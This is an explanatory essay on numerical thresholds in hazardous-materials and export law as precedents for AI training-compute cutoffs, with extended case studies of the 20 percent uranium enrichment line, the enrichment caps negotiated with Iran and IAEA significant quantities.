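# Quantitative thresholds in export control and hazardous materials law as precedents for AI

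## What a quantitative threshold does in law

A quantitative threshold is a number in a rule, at or above which a legal duty or restriction applies. Laws on dangerous goods and technologies rely heavily on thresholds for quantities such as the enrichment level of uranium, the weight of a chemical in a warehouse, the range of a missile, the length of an encryption key or the speed of a computer. The newest laws set thresholds for the amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. People can often act without telling anybody until they reach the threshold, at which point they may have to file a report, apply for a licence or stop altogether.

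### Why legislators write a number

A legislature can forbid people to keep "a dangerous amount" of a substance without giving a number, leaving an inspector, and later perhaps a court, to decide what that means in each case. Lawyers call an open-ended provision like this a standard, and one that settles the matter beforehand, such as a numerical limit, a rule. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of the choice between them, distinguishes the two by whether the provision's content is decided before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards, as with a standard.

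The timing determines who has to work out how much of the substance is dangerous. If the law contains a number, the regulator does that work once and everyone else uses the result. If it says only "a dangerous amount", every firm has to do the work for itself and then guess whether a judge will agree. Setting a number clearly saves work when thousands of firms store a substance in much the same way, but when three firms carry on an activity in three different ways, the study behind the number might take more work than it saves.

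An invented law makes the rest easier to follow. Suppose it sets a limit of 100 units for some hazardous substance. A firm with 80 units knows where it stands without hiring a lawyer, and an inspector with a scale can check. There is also very little to haggle about. Under a standard, the firm could plead that its safeguards are unusually good or that compliance would cost it unusually much, and it knows its own costs better than the official across the table does. Against a limit of 100 units those pleas are beside the point, because the only open question is how many units the firm has. (The haggling does not disappear, of course. Much of it moves to the moment when somebody has to pick the 100.)

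In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give similar reasons for the popularity of thresholds based on computing power, revenue or spending. They write that such thresholds are imperfect but often easier to administer and explain, and more predictable for the companies they may cover.

### What the number misses

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the danger a rule addresses. The weight of stored chemicals, for example, is a proxy for the harm they could do. The actual harm also depends on how toxic the chemicals are, how well the owner guards them, who lives nearby and which way the wind blows, but weight is the one relevant fact that an inspector can establish quickly.

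Drafters can give too much weight to ease of measurement. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a critique of AI security policy, argues that officials were worried about the effects of AI systems but based their triggers on inputs, such as the computing power behind a model, because inputs were easy to measure. The same criticism would apply to any law whose drafters started with what they could measure and worked back to the danger.

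Because a proxy tracks the danger only approximately, it produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless case above the threshold, and a false negative is a dangerous case below it. Under the invented law, a university that keeps 120 units, heavily diluted, in a guarded vault is a false positive, and a trader who keeps 80 units of concentrate in an unlocked shed beside a school is a false negative. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A limit of 50 would cover the trader but also many harmless stores, while a limit of 200 would exempt the university but also more dangerous stores. To reduce both errors at once, the drafters need a better proxy, perhaps weight multiplied by concentration, though inspectors would then need a laboratory as well as a scale to measure it.

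People who defend thresholds seldom deny any of this. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes international rules enforced through devices on AI chips, grants that technical thresholds are always imperfect but calls them feasible, citing the existing US export rule for AI chips as a proof of concept. The rule shows that officials can write a workable definition, but not that the definition tracks the danger well. As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions. This would help the university, but it would also bring back some of the judgment and pleading that the number was meant to avoid.

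### What crossing the line sets off

How much an error matters depends on what happens at the threshold, which may be a ban, a licence requirement, a duty to report, a stricter grade of protection, or a closer look by the authorities.

If the invented law bans holdings of 100 units or more, the university with 120 harmless units has to give up part of its stock and perhaps the research that depends on it. Nobody ever examines the vault, so nobody discovers the mistake. A licence requirement is milder, because an official can notice the dilution and approve the application, but the university still loses some months and a fee, and a smaller institution might not apply at all. If the threshold triggers a stricter grade of protection, the work continues, but the university has to pay for fences and alarms that the vault does not need. A duty to report takes somebody an afternoon of paperwork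 each year. If the threshold leads only to a closer look, an inspector visits, sees diluted material behind a locked door, and requires nothing more.

A threshold that triggers a ban differs from one that triggers an inquiry in more than the severity of the duty. Under a ban, the number alone decides, so any flaw in the proxy becomes a flaw in the outcome, whereas an inquiry can correct such flaws.

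*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the most systematic defence of such cutoffs for AI, argues on this basis that a crude proxy should carry light, provisional duties. A legislator who wants to impose burdensome, final ones should first find a better proxy. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) applies the same reasoning to training compute, arguing that it is good enough as a first filter but too poor a guide to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

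Regulators have long made routine use of filters of this kind. Heim and Koessler cite the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, which first check whether contaminants exceed a certain concentration and proceed to a thorough study only if they do. They also cite the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks they create. Officials use the user threshold to decide where to start looking, not to mark the point at which a platform becomes dangerous, so it need not be very accurate.

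If crossing a threshold triggers a closer look instead of a ban, false positives do less harm, but false negatives do as much as before. The trader with 80 units in a shed escapes either measure, and the harm he might do is the same. This is a reason to set a screening threshold low, since each reduction catches more such traders and the extra false positives do little harm. A ban calls for a higher threshold because each false positive does more harm. Heim and Koessler draw the second of these conclusions, that stricter requirements should, other things being equal, go with higher thresholds. A screening threshold can also be too low, because someone has to read every report, and an agency that receives ten thousand forms from harmless stores may overlook the one that mattered.

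Legislators can combine the two by using graded categories, a series of thresholds that each bring stricter duties than the last. The invented law might require a report at 100 units and a licence at 1,000, and forbid private holdings at 10,000. Several proposals for international AI agreements use graded categories. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight of them, separates "strict" thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Three of the proposals set both thresholds for the total computation used to train a model, and in all three the prohibition begins at a hundred times the level of the licence or monitoring duty. The levels themselves differ widely, and one proposal's ban begins at a lower level than the other two proposals' licence or monitoring duties.

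### How people respond, and how the rules answer

People can plan around a published number. A holder with 120 units can avoid the 100-unit law by selling 21 and keeping 99. If many holders do the same, the result is bunching, an unusual concentration of firms, products or stocks just below a threshold. Economists look for it by counting holders at each size and checking for a spike just below the threshold and a gap just above it.

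Bunching is harder to interpret than to spot. The spike at 99 may mean that the law worked and there is now less of the substance. It may equally mean that someone else is storing the missing 21 units, or that holders are reporting less than they have.

The holder may keep all 120 units but divide them into two lots of 60, recorded separately. Each lot falls below 100, so no duty applies, although the 120 units could still do the same damage. The law usually counters this practice, called splitting, with an aggregation rule, which adds separate holdings together before comparing them with the threshold. The two lots then count as 120 units, and the duty applies.

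An aggregation rule must specify whether it counts everything in one building, everything with one owner, or everything that one buyer acquires in a year. A holder can avoid a per-building limit by renting a second building, or a per-owner limit by setting up a company and selling it some of the stock. Many drafters extend the rule to affiliated companies, but each extension loses some of the simplicity that made a numerical threshold attractive, because inspectors then have to trace shareholdings as well as weigh material.

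Export law also has catch-all controls, which restrict shipments below the threshold when the exporter knows of, or the government suspects, a dangerous end use. If the invented law also governed exports, a dealer could ordinarily ship 60 units abroad without permission, but under a catch-all control he would need a licence if he knew that the buyer was making a weapon. The control adds a standard to the rule to deal with the threshold's false negatives. It also leaves exporters less certain of their legal position, which can now depend on what a prosecutor later claims they knew as well as on the size of the shipment.

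*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), the best-known critique of such thresholds in AI, connects these manoeuvres with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. The paper's historical parallel is the Soviet five-year plan, which set targets for the quantity of goods. Factories produced the quantity, but many of the goods were so poor that people threw them away. A factory manager trying to reach a quota and a chemical dealer trying to stay under a threshold have opposite incentives, but both can comply with the number while defeating its purpose.

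Thresholds also go out of date even when nobody is trying to evade them. Hooker observes that fixed cutoffs have worked well for quantities that cluster around a stable average, such as blood pressure, but argues that they suit fast-changing quantities badly. She prefers thresholds that adjust automatically. The EU, for instance, counts people as at risk of poverty when their income falls below 60 percent of the median, so the line rises with wages without being amended. Such thresholds are less predictable. A firm can check its stock against a limit of 100 units today, but if the limit were "the largest tenth of holdings", it would have to know what every other firm was storing. Somebody must have the power to revise a fixed threshold, and it matters whether that is an agency that can act in months or a legislature that may not return to the subject for decades.

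### FLOP and training compute

AI laws measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A FLOP is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Developers train an AI model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal values, and training compute is the total number of operations this takes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. The speedometer reading would be FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which describes a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Running at full speed for a week (604,800 seconds), one chip performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. At that rate, a thousand chips would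 need slightly more than a year to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Developers have no agreed method of counting. The main dispute is whether to include the smaller rounds of training that follow the first large one, which is another case of the aggregation problem.

AI laws, including the EU's AI Act, now use cutoffs in training compute, and *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes. Both defenders and critics of these cutoffs cite older thresholds and limits. Among the defenders, Heim and Koessler cite pollution screening and platform size, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites the nuclear non-proliferation treaty system. Hooker, a critic, cites the poverty line.

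Whether the older cases support either side depends on how they turned out. Heim and Koessler advise a legislator who is about to regulate AI models to decide which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, what value to set, and which duties to attach. A threshold that has been in force for decades can also be judged by its results. The relevant questions are what harm its drafters wanted to prevent, which proxy they chose, who picked the value and on what evidence, how the people under the rule responded, and who had the power to change the number when it no longer fit the danger.

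## The 20 percent line in uranium enrichment and the caps negotiated with Iran

US officials first set a threshold of 20 percent for uranium enrichment in 1954, and it is one of the oldest thresholds still in use. Inspectors, regulators and reactor designers work with it, though few would recognise the rule it came from.

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, forms of the same element whose atoms differ slightly in weight. About 0.7 percent of the atoms are uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the others are uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment plants remove some of the heavier atoms, which raises the percentage of uranium-235 in what remains. That percentage is the enrichment level. Most commercial reactors run on fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapon-grade uranium is typically above 90 percent.

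The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, calls uranium enriched to less than 20 percent low-enriched uranium (LEU) and uranium at 20 percent or more highly enriched uranium (HEU). The upper part of the LEU range, from about 10 percent to just under 20, is called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). The agency classifies HEU as "direct-use" material and LEU as "indirect-use" material, which a state would have to process further before it could make an explosive.

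The 20 percent line affects how closely inspectors watch a stock of uranium, how well its owner must guard it and whether a supplier will agree to export it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no maximum enrichment, and a country that goes above 20 percent under inspection does not break the treaty by doing so. The quantity of uranium needed for a weapon falls gradually as enrichment rises, with no abrupt change at 20 percent, so someone had to choose where to draw the line.

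### The 1954 memo

In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries, under a policy called Atoms for Peace. In August 1954 his National Security Council backed the export of research reactors and their fuel, provided the fuel was "of less than weapons grade". The council did not define the phrase, so the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, had to turn this standard into a rule.

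*On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) traces the number to a memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, the commission's director of reactor development. Hafstad noted that nobody had officially determined which enrichment levels counted as weapon quality. Scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had advised that uranium enriched to 10 percent would not suit any practical weapon, although they could not set a definite upper limit. He therefore described 10 percent as "safe in any quantity".

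At 20 percent, however, he wrote that making a weapon would "require the utmost ingenuity", which implied that it was possible. So he added a limit on weight. Uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent could be exported as long as no country held more than a certain total, which shrank as enrichment rose and came to about 31 kilograms at 20 percent. Brown and Glaser summarise the principle as never letting a foreign country have enough for a single small weapon.

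Hafstad went above 10 percent to improve the reactors' performance. Research reactors produce neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes. Higher enrichment allows a more compact core and a denser supply of neutrons at the same power, according to *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. American research reactors ran on 93 percent fuel, which the commission did not intend to export. Hafstad calculated that a foreign reactor on 20 percent fuel would need only 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235 than its American counterpart, without a "large sacrifice in cost or usefulness". Officials also had a commercial motive to satisfy customers, because they expected countries that bought an American research reactor to buy a power station later.

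The 20 percent figure was therefore a compromise between the weapon risk and the quality of the reactor. The figure based on weapons advice alone was 10 percent, and Hafstad thought 20 percent acceptable only with the weight cap.

### How the weight cap disappeared

The cap was based on a mistaken forecast of what customers would buy. Hafstad expected most to want very low-power reactors and experimental assemblies, many of which could use 10 percent fuel. He thought 100 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for "three to perhaps fifty" reactors abroad. American manufacturers instead sold several larger reactors modelled on a powerful test reactor in Idaho, and Brazil, Denmark and West Germany all had one by 1958. Each core typically held 20 to 30 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent. With spent fuel stored on site after refuelling, a single reactor could take a country past 31 kilograms.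 Germany and Japan soon had more than one research facility under construction.

In 1958 the United States gave up the enrichment limit too and began to export weapon-grade fuel. Hafstad's formula would have allowed each country far too little of this fuel to run a reactor of any size, so the weight cap lapsed as well. Most of the reactors already abroad switched from LEU to HEU. According to Brown and Glaser, American exports reached almost 2.7 tons in 1967 alone and totaled nearly 18 tons by 1978. Soviet diplomats had warned in 1954 that spreading reactors around the world would also spread material for weapons, but the Soviet Union went on to export reactors too. Both superpowers used reactors to cultivate allies, and IPFM counts about forty countries without nuclear weapons that received research reactors running on weapon-grade uranium from one or the other.

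The enrichment limit returned after India's first nuclear test, in 1974. In 1978 the US government set up the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors programme, which developed new LEU fuels so that civilian reactors could stop using HEU. Congress reinforced the effort in 1992 by allowing HEU exports only where no suitable LEU fuel existed and the customer had agreed to switch when one did. In 2005 it relaxed these conditions for certain producers of medical isotopes. After the attacks of September 2001, fear of nuclear terrorism led the United States and Russia to begin a joint effort to convert the reactors they had exported. Under this effort, officials count a country as cleared of HEU once it has less than one kilogram left.

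Nobody revived the weight cap. Brown and Glaser report that the planners of the 1978 programme did not consider it and that people in the field later forgot it had existed.

### From compromise to definition

Without the cap, 20 percent came to look like a fact about uranium. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), five specialists in nuclear engineering and arms control writing in *Science*, trace the figure through US domestic rules. In the mid-1960s the Atomic Energy Commission organised a new study of how to account for nuclear material and keep it secure. The security rules that followed exempted any quantity of uranium enriched below 20 percent. In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work, adopted 20 percent as the lower limit for weapons-usable uranium in its rule on physical protection.

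It is unclear why both agencies apparently disregarded the earlier advice from Los Alamos, because the details remain classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest some reasons. Uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent was rare at the time, and one research reactor held too little of it to make a weapon practical. The commission's view of safeguards also came from a panel of industry representatives who expected future power stations to burn plutonium. A few kilograms of 20 percent uranium would have seemed a minor concern to anyone who expected plutonium to move around the country by the ton.

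A large IAEA-led study of the nuclear fuel cycle, which reported in 1980, also recommended moving research reactors to 20 percent or less, calling this level "a fully adequate isotopic barrier to weapons usability". The IAEA's first safeguards glossary, published the same year, already had direct-use material starting at 20 percent (Moore 2025, *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*). Brown and Glaser note that this does not quite agree with the 1954 memo, in which Hafstad's reason for a weight cap was that a country with enough 20 percent uranium might not need to enrich it further.

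In November 2025 Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and one of Kemp's co-authors, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about a newly declassified document from nearly fifty years ago. It contains the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's comments on a State Department cable about IAEA safeguards and uranium with a high fissile content. Lyman argues that the document reinforces the case against treating HALEU as harmless, and he wants an urgent international review of the small reactors that would use this fuel. A document that old can show what officials thought when the IAEA was settling its definitions, but weapons scientists would have to judge whether those officials were right, and most of their evidence is still secret.

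### Why the fuel stops at 19.75 percent

At a conference in 1955, the American physicist Alvin Weinberg described test fuel for foreign customers as "20 per cent enriched". Today the usual figure is 19.75 percent. The figure probably changed because uranium at exactly 20 percent now counts as HEU and manufacturers need a margin for error. Kemp and colleagues report that most designers of new power reactors that use HALEU favour 19.75 percent. Extra uranium-235 almost always makes a reactor easier to design, but designers don't add more because of the stigma attached to HEU.

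Reactor fuel is now bunching at 19.75 percent enrichment, as close to the 20 percent line as anyone can comfortably put it. Operators of research reactors came down to that level from around 90 percent, and each conversion left less weapon-grade uranium in the world. Designers of power reactors are moving up to it from the 3 to 5 percent used in existing power stations. A tally of reactors at 19.75 percent would count both changes as the same success, even though the second raises enrichment.

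The converted research reactors use kilograms of fuel, whereas many of the proposed power reactors would each need hundreds or thousands of kilograms. The present line does not distinguish the two because it is based only on the percentage, but a rule that included Hafstad's weight cap would.

### The dispute over HALEU

The quantities began to matter in practice after 2018, when the Nuclear Energy Institute, which lobbies for the American industry, asked the government to make more than a hundred tons of HALEU available each year by the late 2020s. Congress told the Department of Energy in 2020 to share the material with private companies, then provided $700 million for civilian supplies in 2022 and another $2.72 billion for private production of LEU, including HALEU. In August 2026 GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that the department had awarded $1.8 billion to two companies to build HALEU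 capacity.

Kemp and colleagues argue that this money went out before anyone had properly examined the risk. By their estimate, uranium enriched above about 12 percent could be used in a practical weapon, and a single reactor might contain enough to make one. They fear that if HALEU becomes an ordinary commercial fuel, any country that buys it could lawfully keep weapons-usable material, and other governments would have hardly any warning if it decided to build a bomb. They ask Congress to order a new study by the weapons laboratories, with independent peer review because the Department of Energy is promoting the fuel. In the meantime, they think a limit of 10 to 12 percent for power-reactor fuel would be a reasonable balance, with stricter physical protection for significant amounts of anything above it.

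The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, replied in an open letter to *Science* that research reactors around the world had used HALEU for over sixty years with no evidence that anybody had tried to divert it. The society counts everything from 5 to 20 percent as HALEU, which includes material that Kemp's group does not worry about. It added that turning reactor fuel into a working explosive would be extremely complex, and impossible for certain fuels. It also objected to the United States changing an international boundary by itself, and to a study whose proposers had already announced the result.

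The safety record is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes mostly from research reactors, whose small stocks were one reason regulators had been relaxed about the material. It shows little about an industry that would ship the fuel by the ton. The procedural complaint is harder to answer. Kemp and colleagues write that a key outcome of the study "should be" a lower limit, which is odd to specify before the study has started. The IAEA, the American regulator and suppliers in several countries also all use 20 percent, so if only one of them changed its limit, the same fuel would be above the limit in some places and below it in others.

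Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, dispute the technical estimate, but their more interesting argument is about cost. They accept that a limit should come from weighing risks against benefits, and complain that Kemp and colleagues dealt with the benefits in one sentence. That sentence claimed that many reactor designs could go ahead with "only modest economic consequences", and its reference was to the proceedings of a workshop on microreactors, which are a small corner of the industry. Cosgrove and Read then go through the designs that a 10 or 12 percent limit would affect:

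- The very smallest reactors lose many of their neutrons through the sides of the core and need higher enrichment to make up for it.
- Some high-temperature reactors use fuel in the form of tiny coated spheres, which tolerates extreme heat in an accident. The larger ones could probably run on less than 10 percent, but the smaller ones would not be viable.
- Fast reactors, such as the Natrium design from Bill Gates's company TerraPower, need more than 12 percent if they run on uranium at all. Under a lower limit their builders would have to give up or use plutonium, and Cosgrove and Read doubt that this would help non-proliferation.

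The last of these is a real difficulty for the proposal, because a tighter limit on one material can push people towards a worse one. But that doesn't show that 20 percent is the right limit. The 1954 figure also balanced reactor performance against risk, but for reactors that used a few dozen kilograms, and nobody has published the same analysis for reactors that use several tons.

Both sides quote the 1984 congressional testimony of J. Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos for most of three decades. Kemp and colleagues cite him as confirming that uranium is usable in weapons down to 10 percent. Cosgrove and Read quote more of the testimony, where Mark said that such a device was possible to imagine "on paper" but that the penalties were "quite tremendous". He also warned against sorting uranium into black and white categories, and supported considering 50 percent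 fuel for research reactors when the proposal before the committee was 20 percent. His testimony does not fit well with a line at either 12 or 20 percent.

The two camps agreed that someone with access to classified information should study the question. In January 2025 Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, announced that her agency was "finalizing plans" to commission a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. In her statement (NNSA, 2025), she listed reactor type, enrichment level, fuel quantity and fuel form as the factors that matter. A rule that used all four would be a much better proxy for the danger than a single percentage, but much harder to apply. Hruby left office when the administration changed that month. IPFM wrote at the time that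 the study was still expected to go ahead, but it is not clear whether the agency ever commissioned it.

Meanwhile, the agency's actions give some indication of its opinion. In May 2026 it announced that 1.7 tonnes of HALEU had arrived in the United States from a research facility in Japan. World Nuclear News' *USA and Japan mark historic HALEU shipment* reports that the transfer was praised both as a step in reducing proliferation risks and as a contribution to the American fuel supply. On a strict reading of the 20 percent line, the reduction in proliferation risks should have been slight.

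### Why a low cap buys time

A state that enriches its own uranium raises a different problem from one that buys fuel, because it can enrich the uranium further. For such a state, 20 percent is a late place to draw a line, because most of the atoms that must be removed to reach 90 percent are already gone by then. In a sample of 1,400 atoms of natural uranium, 10 are uranium-235. An enrichment plant has to remove 1,200 of the other atoms to reach 5 percent, another 150 to reach 20 percent, and fewer than 40 more to reach 90 percent.

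The count somewhat overstates the effect, because each atom takes more effort to remove as the heavier ones become scarcer. Engineers account for this with a measure called separative work. The table uses the standard formula for it, assuming the plant's waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. The shares change slightly if the waste contains more or less.

| Enrichment level | Atoms left of the original 1,400 | Share of the work towards 90 percent already done |
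|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent (natural) | 1,400 | none |
| 3.67 percent | about 270 | about 60 percent |
| 5 percent | 200 | about two-thirds |
| 20 percent | 50 | about nine-tenths |
| 60 percent | about 17 | about 98 percent |
| 90 percent | about 11 | all |

Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach weapon-grade, which is about 90 percent. This affects breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb once it decided to. A lower cap lengthens breakout time by leaving more work to do. Breakout time also depends on how much uranium the state has already enriched and how many centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich it) it can run, so a cap on the percentage can't control it alone.

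### The red line of 2012

By 2012 Iran was enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent, officially to fuel a research reactor in Tehran. That September the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a drawing of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a red line across it. He wanted other countries to stop Iran before it completed the second of three stages of enrichment, by which he meant accumulating enough medium-enriched uranium to take the final step to a bomb quickly.

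The threshold was thus a quantity of uranium enriched to 20 percent, though Netanyahu did not say how many kilograms. Analysts estimated how much would be enough for a bomb after further enrichment, and for the next year they compared each IAEA report with their estimates. Iran kept producing the material but converted part of it from the gas used in centrifuges into a solid oxide for reactor fuel. The stock of gas stayed below the estimated line, while the total Iran had enriched to 20 percent kept growing.

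The threat may have worked, since Iran had a motive to stay under the line and did so. But Iran also had another plausible reason to make the oxide, because the Tehran reactor needed fuel, and the stock figures alone are not enough to tell which motive counted for more. The oxide was less immediately useful for a bomb than the gas, but chemists can turn it back into gas, so the conversion added some delay without removing the material. Production at 20 percent stopped in January 2014 under an interim agreement, not because of a military strike.

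### The limits of 2015

Iran and six powers, including the United States, reached the full agreement in July 2015. For 15 years, Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. Newsit's *WSJ* (2026), a Greek summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, gives these terms and adds that more than 11 tonnes of uranium enriched to levels up to 20 percent went to Russia under the deal. In exchange, Iran received relief from economic sanctions. The declared aim was to keep Iran's programme exclusively peaceful, and American officials defended the limits to a sceptical Congress mainly by arguing that they would lengthen breakout time.

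Neither the 20 percent line nor the 3.67 percent cap marks a physical boundary. Fuel for power stations is normally enriched to around 3.67 percent, so Iran could say that it was still enriching for civilian purposes, and the other governments could say that Iran was a long way from 20 percent. But enriching uranium to 3.67 percent takes about 60 percent of the work needed to reach weapon grade. A country with a large enough stock could therefore obey the enrichment limit and still be close to a bomb.

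The weight limit capped Iran's stock at 300 kilograms, which at 3.67 percent enrichment contains at most 11 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA's benchmark for one nuclear device is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, so Iran could not have reached it even by enriching the entire permitted stock. It would have had to enrich the rest from natural uranium, and most of the enrichment work is in the early stages.

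Sixty years after Hafstad's memo, diplomats had again combined an enrichment limit with a cap on what one country could hold. The cap was 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas or its equivalent in other chemical forms, which avoided the weakness of the 2012 red line because converting gas into oxide did not by itself remove the material from the count. This is an aggregation rule, though such rules usually add up material across warehouses rather than across chemical forms.

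The 15-year term also came from bargaining, and it became one of the main objections to the deal because uranium would be no safer when the term ended. Supporters answered that 15 years of limits were better than none.

### Sixty percent

The limits did not last long enough to test either view. President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran exceeded both caps in 2019, resumed enrichment to 20 percent in January 2021 and reached 60 percent that April. Iran had accepted the caps in exchange for sanctions relief, and its government argued that it no longer had to keep to them once it lost that relief.

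Just before the Israeli and American strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent and roughly 200 kilograms enriched to 20 percent, according to IAEA figures that Newsit reports. The same article says this material could be enriched to 90 percent in a few weeks, and that the 60 percent stock was enough for about 11 weapons. CBS News' *What it could take for the U.S. to remove highly enriched uranium* gives the number as 10. The difference is probably due to rounding, because 441 kilograms at 60 percent contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 25 kilograms.

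Iran's climb from 20 to 60 percent crossed no further threshold, because the IAEA classes uranium at both levels as highly enriched uranium (HEU) and has no separate category between them and weapon grade. The climb alarmed governments because they understood how little enrichment work remained to reach weapon grade.

Enrichment levels came up again in the negotiations of April 2026, several weeks into a second war that the United States and Israel had begun in late February. Iran offered to dilute its 60 percent uranium to 20 percent at most, according to people involved in the talks. Iran could then have kept the material and described it as civilian. Dilution would have undone some of the enrichment work, but uranium at 20 percent retains about nine-tenths of it. Richard Nephew, who negotiated with Iran for earlier US administrations, said that the material had to leave the country. Trump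 announced on 17 April that Iran had agreed to send it to the United States, but Iran denied this within hours.

By the autumn the American demand had become less exact. Vice President Vance told Reuters in early October that Iran must make a "meaningful" reduction in its enrichment capacity (Bogage, 2026). That is a standard, much like "less than weapons grade" in 1954, and negotiators would still have to find a number for it.

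They would also have to find the uranium. Iran has kept inspectors away from its bombed sites since June 2025, and in November 2026 the IAEA could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of HEU or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). In June, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, mentioned a "widespread impression" that the HEU was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. That impression is less reliable than the near-daily inspections the agency carried out before the strikes. The agency is "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 and has never let it inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly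 concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

In September 2026 the agency's governing board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, 2026). Iran argued in November that it was not legally required to accept full monitoring while under threat of American attack. A ceasefire reached in June had already collapsed. Diplomacy had stalled by early December, according to Hindustan Times' *JD Vance meets Qatari, Emirati officials as US seeks unified message* (2026), although President Pezeshkian said that Iran was still ready for dialogue.

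## How much nuclear material counts: IAEA significant quantities and protection categories

Estimates that Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium could make ten or eleven weapons are based on the IAEA's significant quantity. The agency mainly uses this figure to decide how often inspectors should visit a nuclear site and how much they should check there, though journalists have borrowed it to count bombs. Governments use a second, lower set of thresholds to decide how well the owner must guard the material against theft.

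### The values

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It allows for unavoidable processing losses. The table lists each value with the agency's estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon components. The last column gives the agency's targets for detecting a loss, which *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes from an earlier edition of the glossary.

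| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Target for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233, not in used fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | one month |
| HEU, not in used fuel | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | one month |
| Any of these in used reactor fuel | as above | 1–3 months | three months |
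| Uranium below 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | one year |

The uranium figures count only the uranium-235. A store reaches the 25-kilogram significant quantity with 125 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent enrichment, or about 28 kilograms at 90 percent. Below 20 percent, the significant quantity triples to 75 kilograms, and the target time for detecting a loss rises from a month to a year. As a result, 130 kilograms of uranium is slightly more than one significant quantity at 20 percent enrichment but only about a third of one at 19.75 percent.

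Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, calculates that a state could enrich one significant quantity of uranium from the very top of the LEU range into about three significant quantities of HEU. Most of the uranium-235 would remain after enrichment, so the agency presumably tripled the threshold for LEU to allow for the extra time and equipment the state would need.

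### Provisional figures from 1977

The standard safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty has the IAEA aim for the "timely detection" of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but defines neither phrase. The agency asked the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts, to define them. According to Cochran, the panel spent several years on the problem and decided that it needed numbers for the quantity of material, the time within which inspectors should notice a loss, the probability that they would notice it, and the rate of false alarms. In 1977 it submitted its estimates as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the agency accepted them as such.

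*The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) reports that the IAEA cited a 1967 United Nations document as the source of its significant quantities. An IAEA text explaining the figures conceded that countries with nuclear weapons could use significantly less material with highly sophisticated techniques, but it set these aside as special cases.

When the IAEA estimates how quickly a state could make a weapon, it assumes the worst case, in which the state has already built and tested everything else it needs and lacks only the nuclear material. But when it estimates how much material the state would need, it assumes a beginner making a first weapon by undemanding methods. These assumptions fit together oddly, because a state that had secretly prepared everything else might well have learned to use less material too.

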